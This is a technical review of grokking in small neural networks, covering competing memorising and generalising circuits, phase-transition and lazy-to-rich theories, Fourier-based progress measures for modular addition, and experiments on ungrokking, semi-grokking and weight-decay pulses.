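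*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analysed training as a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards the rich one. Early in 2026, Xu and colleagues noted that nobody had rigorously proved that this transition causes grokking. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (September 2026), Pracher, de Jong and colleagues presented what they believe is the first quantitative theory linking this transition to grokking.

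Their theory starts from the error that remains after the network has every training label right. They consider squared loss, where weight decay keeps pulling the outputs towards zero and so prevents a perfect fit. For a network with one hidden layer, the share of the target that remains as error in a given direction is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is now the strength of weight decay, suitably scaled, and $\Lambda$ measures how easily parameter changes can move the outputs in that direction. If $\lambda = 0.01$, the remaining share is 2% when $\Lambda = 1$ and 67% when $\Lambda = 0.01$. The error is therefore largest, relative to the target, where the current features are weakest. It continues to drive changes in the features, and under the theory's assumptions $\Lambda$ grows in the directions that matter for the task.

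The theory predicts a delay proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is again the learning rate. Pracher and colleagues found this scaling in two kinds of small network trained on modular addition, across thousands of combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The derivation follows one direction at a time and assumes that correcting the output in that direction also strengthens the corresponding features. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling is weak evidence for feature learning, because ridge regression on fixed features shows the same dependence.

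The feature-learning account of the jump closely resembles the crossover. The right answer's lead over its strongest competitor can grow smoothly, and accuracy rises sharply if that lead becomes positive at similar feature strengths on many inputs. On this view, feature learning explains why the right answer gains strength late, but a threshold still turns that gain into an abrupt behavioural flip.

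*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) questions whether training switches abruptly between regimes. It found that the internal representations improved slowly throughout training, while the final step that reads answers from them stayed biased towards the training data until the representations were good enough. This is closer to steady growth that changes behaviour once it passes a threshold than to a sudden start of feature learning.

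### Phase transitions

Some researchers propose that grokking is a phase transition in the sense used in statistical physics. In a first-order transition, such as freezing, two states are stable at the same time and the preferred one changes from one to the other. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) illustrates this with a polynomial. With two of its constants equal to 1, it becomes

$$S = \frac{r\,m^2}{2} - \frac{m^4}{4} + \frac{m^6}{6}$$

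Here $m$ is the order parameter, a number that distinguishes the two states, and the system favours the value of $m$ that minimises $S$. As $r$ falls gradually, that value stays at 0 until $r$ reaches 0.1875, then jumps to a size of about 0.87 without passing through the values in between.

The paper develops such a theory for attention that learns to copy earlier input, and concludes that the order parameter need not change gradually before it jumps. If grokking worked this way, a progress measure based on that quantity might give no warning. However, the jump is in the optimum. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, so an actual run still has to pass through intermediate values, perhaps quickly.

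*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) credits Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel with the first formal model of grokking as a first-order transition. Their simulations showed hysteresis, meaning the switching point depends on the direction from which the system approaches it.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* that a steep curve from one network cannot establish a phase transition. In physics, a true transition gets sharper as the system grows, while a smooth change does not. They used the modulus in modular addition as the measure of size and trained small transformers with 13 moduli, ten training-set fractions and 50 random starts for each combination. Their order parameter measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in a few directions.

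The change sharpened as the modulus grew, around a training fraction of 39% in one sweep and 42% in a finer one. Variation between runs near the boundary also kept growing with the modulus, and a statistical comparison strongly favoured continued growth over a simple curve that levels off. One diagnostic suggested a first-order transition at the two largest moduli, but the individual runs did not separate into two groups, so whether the transition is first-order remains open.

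Bi and colleagues varied the amount of data and measured the networks at the end of training. Their results suggest that the outcome depends sharply on the amount of data, but they don't show that a single run changes suddenly. Competition between circuits could produce the same dependence, since the amount of data affects which circuit is more efficient. In Varma and colleagues' model, the best division of weight shifts smoothly with efficiency when $\kappa$ is below 2, but switches entirely from one circuit to the other when $\kappa$ is above 2. A phase transition could therefore be a form of competition between circuits.

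### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Accuracy on unseen inputs can look similar in all these cases. Researchers can learn more from closely spaced checkpoints if they also record the logit gap, the output of each circuit in isolation, and a continuous score.

| Explanation | Logit gap on unseen inputs | Growing circuit in isolation | Continuous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition with steady growth | Starts negative and rises steadily through zero | Strengthens throughout the wait | Loss falls before accuracy rises |
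| All-or-nothing scoring | Can rise steadily for each token | No particular pattern | Accuracy per token rises steadily |
| Fading leftovers, as in linear models | Closes as wrong contributions shrink | Constant or absent | Loss falls steadily |
| Multi-part circuit | Nearly flat, then rises steeply | Nearly flat, then rises steeply | Improves suddenly |
| Lazy to rich | Rises as features improve | Strengthens as features change | Improves as features change |
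| First-order transition | Changes abruptly | Changes abruptly | Improves abruptly |

For single-token answers, the logit gap (the right answer's logit minus its competitor's) is more informative than the probability, which can stay near zero while the gap closes. But the gap rises by 2 whether the right answer's logit rises by 2 or its competitor's falls by 2, so it doesn't show which logit changed.

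Isolating the circuits resolves this. In the earlier worked example, the network gave the right answer a probability of 0.2% when the generalising weight was 2. Removing the memorising circuit would raise that to 6%, about seven times chance. In the simulation, the generalising weight was about 0.0002 when the memorising weight reached 8, and removing the memorising circuit then would leave the probability almost exactly at chance. In a real network, the test also depends on identifying the two circuits correctly and removing one without disturbing the other.

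Testing the lazy-to-rich explanation requires measuring the features as well as movement, because in earlier work cited by Pracher and colleagues, the quantity behind $\Lambda$ changed substantially before the representational changes that more closely track generalisation. To test for a first-order transition, researchers could raise and then lower the weight decay or the amount of data, and check whether the network switches back at the same point.

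## Measurements inside networks during grokking

Several groups have followed circuits through training, and their results differ on how early the generalising circuit starts to grow. In modular addition, researchers could measure its growth for thousands of epochs before the network's answers changed. In two tasks about odd and even numbers, most of the measured growth came just before the jump in accuracy.

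### The Fourier algorithm

To measure a circuit, researchers first need to know what it computes. Nanda and colleagues worked this out for modular addition by training a one-layer transformer for 40,000 epochs, well past the jump, and then examining its weights and internal activity. The finished network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles:

1. It represents the number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. This places the 113 numbers around a circle. At frequency 14, going from one number to the next means moving 14/113 of the way round.
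2. It multiplies these values for $a$ and $b$ to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. For the cosine, the rule is $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer, because a difference of 113 is a whole number of turns.
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies to get the logit of each answer.

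A single frequency separates some answers poorly. For the pair (50, 80), frequency 14 gives the right answer, 17, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 25 a score of 0.998. Frequency 35 gives 25 a score of −0.990. The main network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five were weighted equally, 17 would score 5 in total and 25 would score about 1.4.

A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted all the other frequencies from the logits, the test loss fell by 70%. When they instead deleted the neuron activity that carried the key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability. Four more networks with different random starts learned the same algorithm, each with its own three or four key frequencies.

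### Restricted and excluded loss

These deletion tests also work on unfinished networks. Nanda and colleagues used them to define two progress measures that they could compute throughout training.

Restricted loss measures how well the generalising circuit would do if nothing else affected the answer. It is calculated by writing the logits for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves across the table of inputs, keeping only a constant and the waves that depend on $a+b$ at the key frequencies, and computing the loss from what remains.

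Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. Each memorised answer belongs to a single pair, so memorisation should be spread thinly over all the frequencies and survive the removal of a few. Excluded loss therefore measures how well the network could still answer the training pairs from memory.

The earlier worked example, in which the weights of the two circuits add up to 10, shows how the measures should behave if they separate the circuits perfectly. Keeping a single circuit with weight $w$ gives a loss of $\ln(1 + 112e^{-w})$, so the values are:

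| $w_G$ | $w_M$ | Loss on unseen inputs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Top answer, unseen input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6.04 | 2.78 | 0.04 | wrong |
| 4 | 6 | 2.34 | 1.12 | 0.24 | wrong |
| 5 | 5 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 0.56 | tie |
| 6 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.12 | right |
| 8 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2.78 | right |

Restricted loss falls and excluded loss rises as the generalising circuit takes over. In the first two rows, the full network still gives the memorised wrong answer, but the restricted network already gives the right one.

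### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

With these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

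Training loss also stayed flat during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, while the network relied less and less on memory. The sum of its squared weights fell over the same period, which suggests that weight decay drove the change. These measurements are the clearest evidence that a generalising circuit can grow for a long time without changing the network's answers. The growth was not perfectly steady, though, since the restricted-loss curve bends at about the point where grokking begins.

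The jump in test accuracy came during cleanup, after most of the circuit had formed. Nanda and colleagues also measured accuracy with only the key frequencies kept, and this restricted network generalised before the full one did. The key frequencies already supported the right answer on unseen pairs, but other contributions to the logits were masking it. The jump therefore depended on removing those contributions as well as strengthening the circuit.

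Nanda and colleagues attribute cleanup to weight decay, which favours the more efficient Fourier circuit. The squared weights fell sharply in this phase, as we would expect if they are right. But restricted loss was still falling, so the generalising circuit was improving while the memorised solution faded. The curves do not show how much each change contributed to the jump in test performance.

The flat test loss during circuit formation does not fit the simplest version of the two-circuit model. In the worked example, the loss on unseen inputs falls from 6.04 to 2.34 before any answer changes, so something in the real network must have offset the growing support for the right answers. The memorising circuit's wrong answers on unseen pairs may have strengthened at the same time, keeping the logit gap roughly constant. If so, the gap closed mostly during cleanup, although the generalising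 circuit had been growing for much longer.

The same phases appeared in the four other runs. Memorisation ended by about epoch 1,400 in all five, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied. In a two-layer transformer, excluded loss also changed fairly smoothly before generalisation, although sudden instabilities during training made this harder to interpret. Excluded loss never rose in a run without weight decay, which did not grok, so a long training run is not enough to make it rise.

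### Splitting the logits

Computing restricted loss requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. Varma and colleagues avoided this by including all 56 distinct frequencies. They trained a one-layer transformer of the same size and put its logits for every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$ into one list, $Z$, of $113^3$ or about 1.44 million numbers. For each frequency, the values of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ form another list of the same length. Scaling that list to unit length gives $\hat{Z}_k$, and the logits then split into two parts:

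$$Z_{\text{trig}} = \sum_{k=1}^{56} (Z \cdot \hat{Z}_k)\,\hat{Z}_k, \qquad Z_{\text{mem}} = Z - Z_{\text{trig}}$$

The first part contains everything in the logits that matches the Fourier algorithm. Varma and colleagues assume the rest comes from the memorising circuit, because they do not know how memorisation works in detail and so cannot isolate it directly. They measure each circuit's strength by the correct answer's logit in the corresponding part.

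They show the results for one randomly picked run:

| Step | State of the network |
|---|---|
| 200 | Training accuracy is perfect, test loss has risen, and parameter size is at its peak |
| 1,500 | The generalising logit has overtaken the memorising logit |
| 3,500 | Test loss starts to fall |
| 6,000 | The network generalises well |

Between steps 200 and 1,500, both logits rose while the parameters shrank. Varma and colleagues suggest that training was removing parameters that contributed little. The rise in both logits also supports the idea that the two circuits can strengthen together for a while, so growth in one does not immediately change the network's answers.

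The generalising logit overtook the memorising logit 2,000 steps before the test loss began to fall. In the lookup-table model, the answers change as soon as one logit overtakes the other. Varma and colleagues acknowledge two flaws in their measure, and these can explain the lag.

One limitation is that the split does not cleanly separate the generalising circuit from the memorising one. Both circuits favour the right answer on training pairs, so the trigonometric part includes some of the memorising circuit's output. Varma and colleagues therefore expect their measure to overstate the generalising circuit and understate the memorising one.

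The lookup tables give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a network has memorised 30% of the pairs, gives random wrong answers to the others, and has no generalising circuit. The split would still assign about 29% of the right-answer logit on training pairs to the generalising circuit. If a generalising circuit then started to grow, it would appear to overtake the memorising circuit when its weight was only about 42% of the memorising weight. In the worked example, this apparent overtaking happens when $w_G$ is about 3, but the answers change when it is 5. These figures come from idealised tables, and a real memorising circuit may overlap with the Fourier patterns to a different degree.

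By the same calculation, keeping only five frequencies would capture less than 3% of the memorising circuit's right-answer logit. Restricted loss is therefore likely to separate the circuits better, but it requires choosing the frequencies after training.

The measure's other flaw is that it tracks only the right answer's logit. On an unseen pair, the memorising circuit worsens predictions by raising a wrong answer's logit, and this can continue after its support for right answers has disappeared. Varma and colleagues saw signs of this late in the run. After about step 4,000, the test loss kept improving even though the memorising logit was already close to zero and the generalising logit was falling. They infer that training was still removing wrong-answer logits, as in the cleanup phase.

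The visible change in this run was only relatively abrupt. The test loss took about 2,500 steps to go from its first fall to good generalisation, more than 40% of the first 6,000 steps. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, cleanup lasted 4,600 epochs, about a third of the first 14,000. Accuracy may rise over a shorter period, since loss can start to fall before any answer changes.

### Late growth in sparse parity

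Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a more sudden change in a different task, sparse parity. The input is a string of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to discover which three. The researchers trained networks with a single layer of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples and repeated the experiment with five random starts.

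To find the neurons that determined the answers, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons from smallest to largest and looked for the smallest remaining set that still reproduced all the network's predictions. This set was large before the jump. Afterwards, it contained 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons in the five runs. These sizes match two known ways of computing the product of three values, one of which assigns a neuron to each of the eight possible combinations. They suspect that their networks had learned a version of these methods but did not confirm it.

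They then traced the surviving neurons back through training. Until just before the jump, these neurons' weights were on average about as large as those of the other neurons, or of a random group of the same size. The surviving neurons then grew rapidly and soon dominated the predictions, while most of the others shrank towards zero. This resembles the S-shaped growth in some of the theoretical models more than the steady growth in the worked example.

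However, weight size is an indirect measure of a circuit. A neuron can shift its weights towards the three relevant inputs without becoming any larger, and weight size would miss this progress. Merrill and colleagues cite earlier work by Barak and colleagues that found measures that showed progress before the transition. Merrill and colleagues also chose neurons that were among the largest at the end of training, so these neurons had to outgrow the others at some point, and only the timing of that growth is informative.

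Merrill and colleagues also found that the competing circuit does more than memorise. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition and division. On addition, test accuracy was already above chance before the jump, and it matched the share of test pairs that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result. For example, a network that had memorised the answer for (50, 80) could also answer (80, 50). The networks had no such early success on division, because the order of the numbers matters there. The part of the logits that Varma and colleagues label as memorisation may therefore include a simple form of generalisation, and they too acknowledge that some memorising circuits treat the two orders alike.

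### A 50-epoch lead

The difference between addition and sparse parity could come from the measures, since one study used loss and the other used weight size. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, provide a closer comparison because they adapted restricted and excluded loss to another task. Their network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 47 and has to decide whether they have the same parity (both even or both odd). It has four hidden layers of 128 neurons and was trained on 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs.

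The right answers form a checkerboard when laid out in a 48 × 48 table, so Lin and Wang could isolate the rule without choosing any frequencies from the finished network. Their restricted version keeps only a constant and the checkerboard pattern in the logits, and their excluded version removes the checkerboard.

They applied the measures to four runs with clear grokking. The restricted loss on test data stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau, which lasted thousands of epochs, and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. They recorded both losses every 25 epochs at this stage, so the lead was about two measurements long. In the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues, the lead was about 8,000 epochs.

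Excluded loss also differed between the two tasks. In modular addition it rose throughout circuit formation, as the network came to rely on the rule for its training answers. In parity matching it kept falling during the plateau, as the network was still getting better at fitting the training data without the rule, and rose only around the time of generalisation.

Lin and Wang also tried two measures based on the work of Barak and colleagues. The parameters' distance from their starting values levelled off early in training. The checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer's activity stayed near zero until around the jump. None of these measures gave a useful early warning.

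The simplest reading is that the generalising circuit in this task really forms late. The network has several layers, and the circuit may need working parts in all of them before it can affect the output. The earlier calculation for multi-part circuits showed how this can produce a long wait followed by rapid growth.

Another possibility is that the network was making progress these measures could not detect. They cover only the output, the last hidden layer and the total movement of the parameters, so they could miss a partial mechanism in an earlier layer. There is some evidence for such hidden change, because brief changes to weight decay began to shift the time of generalisation in an orderly way about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%. This shows that the network's response to training had changed, but it does not identify a growing circuit.

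Only 177 of 1,000 initial runs reached 95% test accuracy by the end of training. Of these, Lin and Wang kept the 105 that took at least 5,000 epochs to go from fitting the training data to 60% test accuracy, and under 1,000 epochs to rise from 55% to 75%. Selecting for a long wait and a quick rise may favour networks whose circuits grow late, so the 50-epoch lead may not be typical even for this task.

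### Deeper networks and repeated runs

More generally, depth might make circuit growth less gradual. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. They swapped the activity of individual attention heads between two inputs and measured the effect on the logits. At step 1,000, when the network had memorised the training data, the influential heads were spread across all the layers. By step 100,000, they were mostly in the first 16 and last 16 layers, and skipping heads in the middle layers barely affected accuracy.

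Over the same transition, the network's representation of numbers settled into a ring and became concentrated in a few frequencies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generalisation is "not acquired incrementally". Their evidence for this is weak, because they compared the network's structure only at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. A change between steps 1,000 and 10,000 could have been sudden or taken most of those 9,000 steps.

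Nanda and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to track how strongly a few frequencies dominated the network. The coefficient rose slowly at first and sharply only during cleanup, after excluded loss had been rising for thousands of epochs. A network can apparently build much of its generalising circuit before it clears away the other frequencies. The same run can therefore look more or less sudden depending on the progress measure.

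Relying on a single run adds further uncertainty. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) repeatedly trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on several arithmetic tasks. In ten runs of addition modulo 10 with different random seeds, the jump came between about epoch 320 and epoch 760. Averaging test accuracy over such runs would produce a more gradual curve than any single run.

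Ootani also found that repeated runs overturned three striking conclusions from single runs. One was that the number of processor threads determined whether the network grokked. Across 300 paired comparisons, changing the number of threads altered the outcome in 49 but had no detectable effect on the overall success rate. The step numbers that Varma and colleagues report come from one run, and another run could have quite different timings, so the numbers are best read as an example of the order of events.

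The same experiments raise doubts about how far Fourier measures transfer. The small transformer's outputs became more periodic when it generalised, but its internal representations of the digits did not form the circle that Nanda and colleagues found. A measure based on that circle would have missed the change. Ootani also cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which some networks solved modular addition with a "pizza" algorithm instead of the "clock" method of adding angles.

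### Correlation and hindsight

Most of this evidence is correlational. Deleting the key frequencies from a network shows that its answers depend on them at that moment, but not why the circuit grew or whether its growth caused the later jump. Merrill and colleagues, for example, say only that they believe the growth of a few neurons probably caused the sparse circuit to take over. Weight decay could strengthen one circuit and weaken the other, so measurements of the two may change together even if neither circuit directly affects the other. Experiments that change the balance between the circuits provide a stronger test.

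Another problem is that researchers built most of these measures after they knew the final mechanism. Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network, though the curves looked broadly similar when they instead computed excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and took the highest value. This version and the split used by Varma and colleagues don't require knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, but both still require knowing that it will solve the task with Fourier patterns. Someone watching an unfamiliar network would not know this.

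Even a good measure of the growing circuit may not predict when behaviour will change. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to forecast when the jump will happen. The crossover also depends on the strength of the memorising circuit. Suppose the generalising weight $w_G$ is 3 and grows by 0.0005 per step, while the memorising weight $w_M$ is 7. The crossover comes after 4,000 steps if $w_M$ falls at the same rate, but after 8,000 if it stays at 7. A forecast would therefore also need a reliable measure of the wrong-answer logits on unseen inputs, which the right-answer logits used by Varma and colleagues do not include.

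## Experiments that shift the balance between the circuits

If competition between circuits causes the flip, strengthening or weakening either circuit should shift, prevent or reverse the flip. Most experiments test this indirectly by changing the amount of training data, the weight decay or the network size, so they also need evidence of how the change affects each circuit.

### The cost of memorising more data

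Varma and colleagues argue that adding training data should lower the efficiency of memorising but not of generalising. Efficiency here means the size of the logits a network produces for a given parameter size. A network that computes the rule already answers a new training example correctly, so its parameters need to change little. A network that only memorises has to store the new answer, and it needs larger parameters to do this while keeping its other logits as high as before.

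"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" compares the parameter sizes of networks that have similar logits but contain only one kind of circuit. The purely memorising networks were trained on random answers, which follow no rule. The purely generalising networks were trained on large sets of real sums and checked to confirm that Fourier patterns accounted for more than 95% of the size of their logits. The experiments varied the number of examples, the weight decay and the random seed.

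The memorising networks needed larger parameters to produce the same logits when they had more examples to store, while the generalising networks needed about the same parameter size regardless of dataset size. Efficiency also varied widely between random seeds, and at the extremes a memorising network could be more efficient than a generalising one. Varma and colleagues suggest that different seeds lead to different versions of the same algorithm, for example with different key frequencies, and that some versions are more efficient than others.

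Networks trained on random answers only approximate the memorising circuit inside a grokking network. Real sums have some structure that such a circuit can use, since (50, 80) and (80, 50) have the same answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

These results imply a critical dataset size, at which the two circuits are equally efficient. With fewer examples, weight decay favours memorising, and with more it favours generalising. The lookup-table model shows what this does to the final balance. With $\kappa = 1.2$, as in the simulation, the best weights satisfy

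$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\right)^3$$

At the critical dataset size, $P_M$ equals $P_G$, so the two weights are equal.

The strength of weight decay does not appear in this formula because it multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. Stronger weight decay makes the final logits smaller and can change how long training takes, but it does not change which circuit dominates. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted the same critical dataset size for any weight decay above zero.

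### Ungrokking

The theory also predicts that grokking can run backwards, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. If a network that has learned the rule continues training on fewer examples than the critical dataset size, memorising those examples takes smaller parameters than keeping the rule, so weight decay should gradually shift weight back to the memorising circuit.

To test the prediction, researchers first trained a one-layer transformer on all 12,769 pairs in addition modulo 113, then continued training it on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The network had trained on the test pairs in the first stage, so it was now failing on pairs it had previously answered correctly. Final test accuracy changed sharply with subset size, and this relationship was almost the same for different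 strengths of weight decay.

Nine other tasks gave similar results, though less uniformly. Test accuracy fell in many of them, often to nearly zero, and in most the threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

Neural networks often forget old material when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, but this network had no new material. The rule still gave the right answer to every remaining example, so the network had no errors to correct. Weight decay is the obvious candidate for what pushed it away from the rule.

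Ungrokking can also happen without competing circuits. In ridge regression with more coefficients than examples, removing data harms predictions because weight decay erases whatever the remaining examples no longer determine. The sharp threshold is more distinctive of competing circuits. If the examples point in random directions, a linear model keeps a share of the target roughly proportional to the number of examples, so its error grows gradually as data are removed.

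### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. Depending on $\kappa$, one circuit may take all the weight or the two may share it. If one takes it all, the network either groks or doesn't. If they share it, test accuracy rises late but stops partway, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking.

Semi-grokking was hard to find because the time to grok rises extremely fast as the training set shrinks, and the critical size varies with the random seed. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 10 seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size, hoping that some seeds would happen to produce evenly matched circuits. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, and the example they show in detail finished with 83% test accuracy.

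Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels, before they generalised fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. The parameter size dropped suddenly during the second rise. Varma and colleagues speculate that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit, but they chose this run by hand and did not identify the circuits involved. They also have no explanation for a later rise in the run's test loss.

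An even balance between the circuits produces middling accuracy only if unseen inputs differ in how strongly the memorising circuit supports a wrong answer, as in the earlier example with the multiplier $m$. If the two weights settle at the same value, the network is right on inputs with $m$ below 1 and wrong on inputs with $m$ above 1. Semi-grokking is therefore a sign that different inputs switch between wrong and right at different balances. This spread is much harder to see when training moves quickly past those balances.

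### One critical size or several

Semi-grokking and ungrokking happen at different dataset sizes, whereas a single critical dataset size for each network would put them at about the same number of examples. One network that started from random parameters reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already learned the rule fell to about 70% only when their training set shrank to between 800 and 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

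This dependence on the starting point resembles the hysteresis that some phase-transition models of grokking predict. It also suggests that networks starting from random parameters got stuck with worse circuits. When Varma and colleagues compared the two starting points on small datasets, the networks that began with the rule always ended with a lower training loss. The two interpretations are compatible, since a system with hysteresis can stay in a state that is no longer the best.

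### A smooth balance and a steep accuracy curve

The balance between the circuits also depends on data in the finished networks from the ungrokking experiment. The experiment used 70 networks, with 10 seeds at each of seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs. Varma and colleagues divided the generalising circuit's logit for the right answer by the memorising circuit's logit for the same answer. Among networks with similar parameter sizes, this ratio rose steadily with the amount of data, across six orders of magnitude.

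A change that large can be smooth and still have a steep effect on accuracy. If the ratio rose evenly on a logarithmic scale over the whole range of subset sizes, every 10% increase in data would multiply it by about 2.7. Only 24% more data would then take the memorising logit from three times the size of the generalising one to a third of its size.

A small change in efficiency can be enough to change the ratio this much. In the lookup-table model, changing the ratio of weights by six orders of magnitude requires the relative cost of memorising to rise a hundredfold if $\kappa = 1.2$, but only about 2.2-fold if $\kappa = 1.8$. The measured ratios come from the imperfect logit split described earlier, so they are better evidence of the trend than of the right value for $\kappa$.

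Varma and colleagues describe a sharp transition in test accuracy when they plot it against subset size for different strengths of weight decay, but a smooth dependence when they group networks by parameter size. How sharp the change looks therefore depends partly on how they group the runs. Both plots compare finished networks trained on different amounts of data, so they do not show how fast the balance between the circuits changes within a single run.

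### Weight-decay pulses

Lin and Wang tested how a brief change in weight decay affects the delay before generalisation. During the plateau, they saved a network's complete state, including the optimiser's, and made ten copies. Each copy trained with slightly stronger or weaker weight decay for the next 500 epochs, then returned to the original setting until it generalised or reached epoch 40,000. Lin and Wang call the temporary change a pulse and its size the dose. They measured how much earlier or later each copy generalised than the undisturbed network.

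The pulses raised or lowered weight decay by 0.05 to 0.25. In parity matching, the main task, the normal weight decay was 5.0, so even the strongest pulse changed it by only 5%. Lin and Wang repeated the procedure every 25 epochs along the plateau in 70 baseline runs, which produced 239,260 disturbed copies. Thirty of the baseline runs were on parity matching, 24 on sparse parity and 16 on a form of modular addition.

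Early in the plateau, a pulse's effect on when the network generalised did not consistently follow the pulse's strength. A stronger pulse could have a smaller effect than a weaker one, or an effect in the opposite direction. Later in the plateau, the network generalised earlier the more a pulse raised weight decay, and later the more it lowered weight decay. In one parity-matching run, this pattern appeared around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance. The undisturbed network did not reach 95% test accuracy until epoch 9,625.

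Lin and Wang also checked whether each copy reached the same kind of solution as the undisturbed network. They took each network's parameters when it first reached 95% test accuracy and measured the test loss at 51 points along the straight line between the two sets. A large rise in loss along this line indicates that the two solutions are separated. Early pulses often led to separated solutions, while late pulses mostly led to solutions connected by a path of low loss. Late pulses therefore affected when the network generalised much more than which solution it reached.

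Gradual shrinkage of the whole network cannot explain why the response to pulses changed in parity matching. If the network generalised once its parameters became small enough, stronger weight decay would speed up the shrinkage, and the responses would become more orderly as the network shrank. But the overall parameter size stayed within about 4% of its starting value during the plateau, and changes in it were almost uncorrelated with changes in how orderly the responses were (median correlation −0.03).

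Weight decay was still active while the total parameter size stayed stable. With Lin and Wang's settings, weight decay alone would have shrunk every parameter by 0.5% per epoch, so updates from the loss must have replaced nearly all of what it removed. Parameter size could also have moved from one circuit to another without changing the total. The pulse experiment is compatible with such a transfer, but Lin and Wang did not measure it.

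The result about parameter size holds only for parity matching. In the other two tasks, the networks' parameters shrank more clearly before the networks generalised, although their responses to pulses also became ordered early. Lin and Wang selected their runs on parity matching and sparse parity but used all 16 on modular addition, and the modular addition runs gave particularly consistent results. They saw a similar pattern in three runs with regularisation that penalises the absolute sizes of the parameters instead of their squares. In those runs, a consistent ordering by dose appeared only shortly before generalisation.

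The unordered early responses do not fit the simplest competition model. In the lookup-table model, there is no obvious reason why stronger weight decay would produce an erratic response once the training answers are right. In the real networks, it may not yet be determined which generalising circuit will form.

### Holding the parameter size fixed

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the role of parameter size more directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first trained a two-layer network on modular addition as usual and recorded its parameter size when test accuracy reached 90%. They then trained an identical copy from the start, but rescaled its parameters after every step to keep their overall size at a chosen multiple $\rho$ of the recorded value.

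The copies generalised at every size within the main range they tested, from 85% to 115% of the recorded value, but larger sizes made them much slower:

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{7.5\rho}$$

By this formula, holding the parameters 10% larger roughly doubles the wait. A single rescaling during the plateau had much less effect. The network returned to its usual size, and the time it took to generalise was within about 15% of normal.

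These results show that a network can generalise without first shrinking to a particular size. This is compatible with the efficiency argument, because training can still lower the loss at a fixed total size by shifting parameter size from one circuit to another that produces larger logits from it. Truong and colleagues did not measure such a transfer. They found that features associated with the Fourier algorithm formed during the same period, but they describe this link as correlational.

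Parameter size can affect the speed of grokking even though gradual shrinkage does not explain Lin and Wang's parity-matching results. The effect depends on the network and the task. Its strength was different in an attention network, it changed when the network rescaled its internal activity, and it carried over only partly to sparse parity. Truong and colleagues also cite studies in which networks grokked while their parameters were growing.

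None of these experiments removes a circuit, but *To grok or not to grok* (2023) comes closer. It trained networks on half of the modular-addition table, with 35% of the answers corrupted, then deleted neurons in order, starting with those whose activity was least concentrated in a few frequencies. A significant proportion could be deleted without making test performance worse. This shows that generalisation in a trained network can depend on only some of its neurons, but it does not test whether deleting the others would make the flip happen earlier. The closest evidence for that comes from Nanda and colleagues, whose restricted network generalised before the full network did.

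### Model size and data

A network's size affects both how fast it memorises and which circuit dominates in the end. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained one-layer transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113. Networks of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples to reach near-perfect test accuracy, while those of width 32 needed about 4,000. Larger networks could also memorise more random answers.

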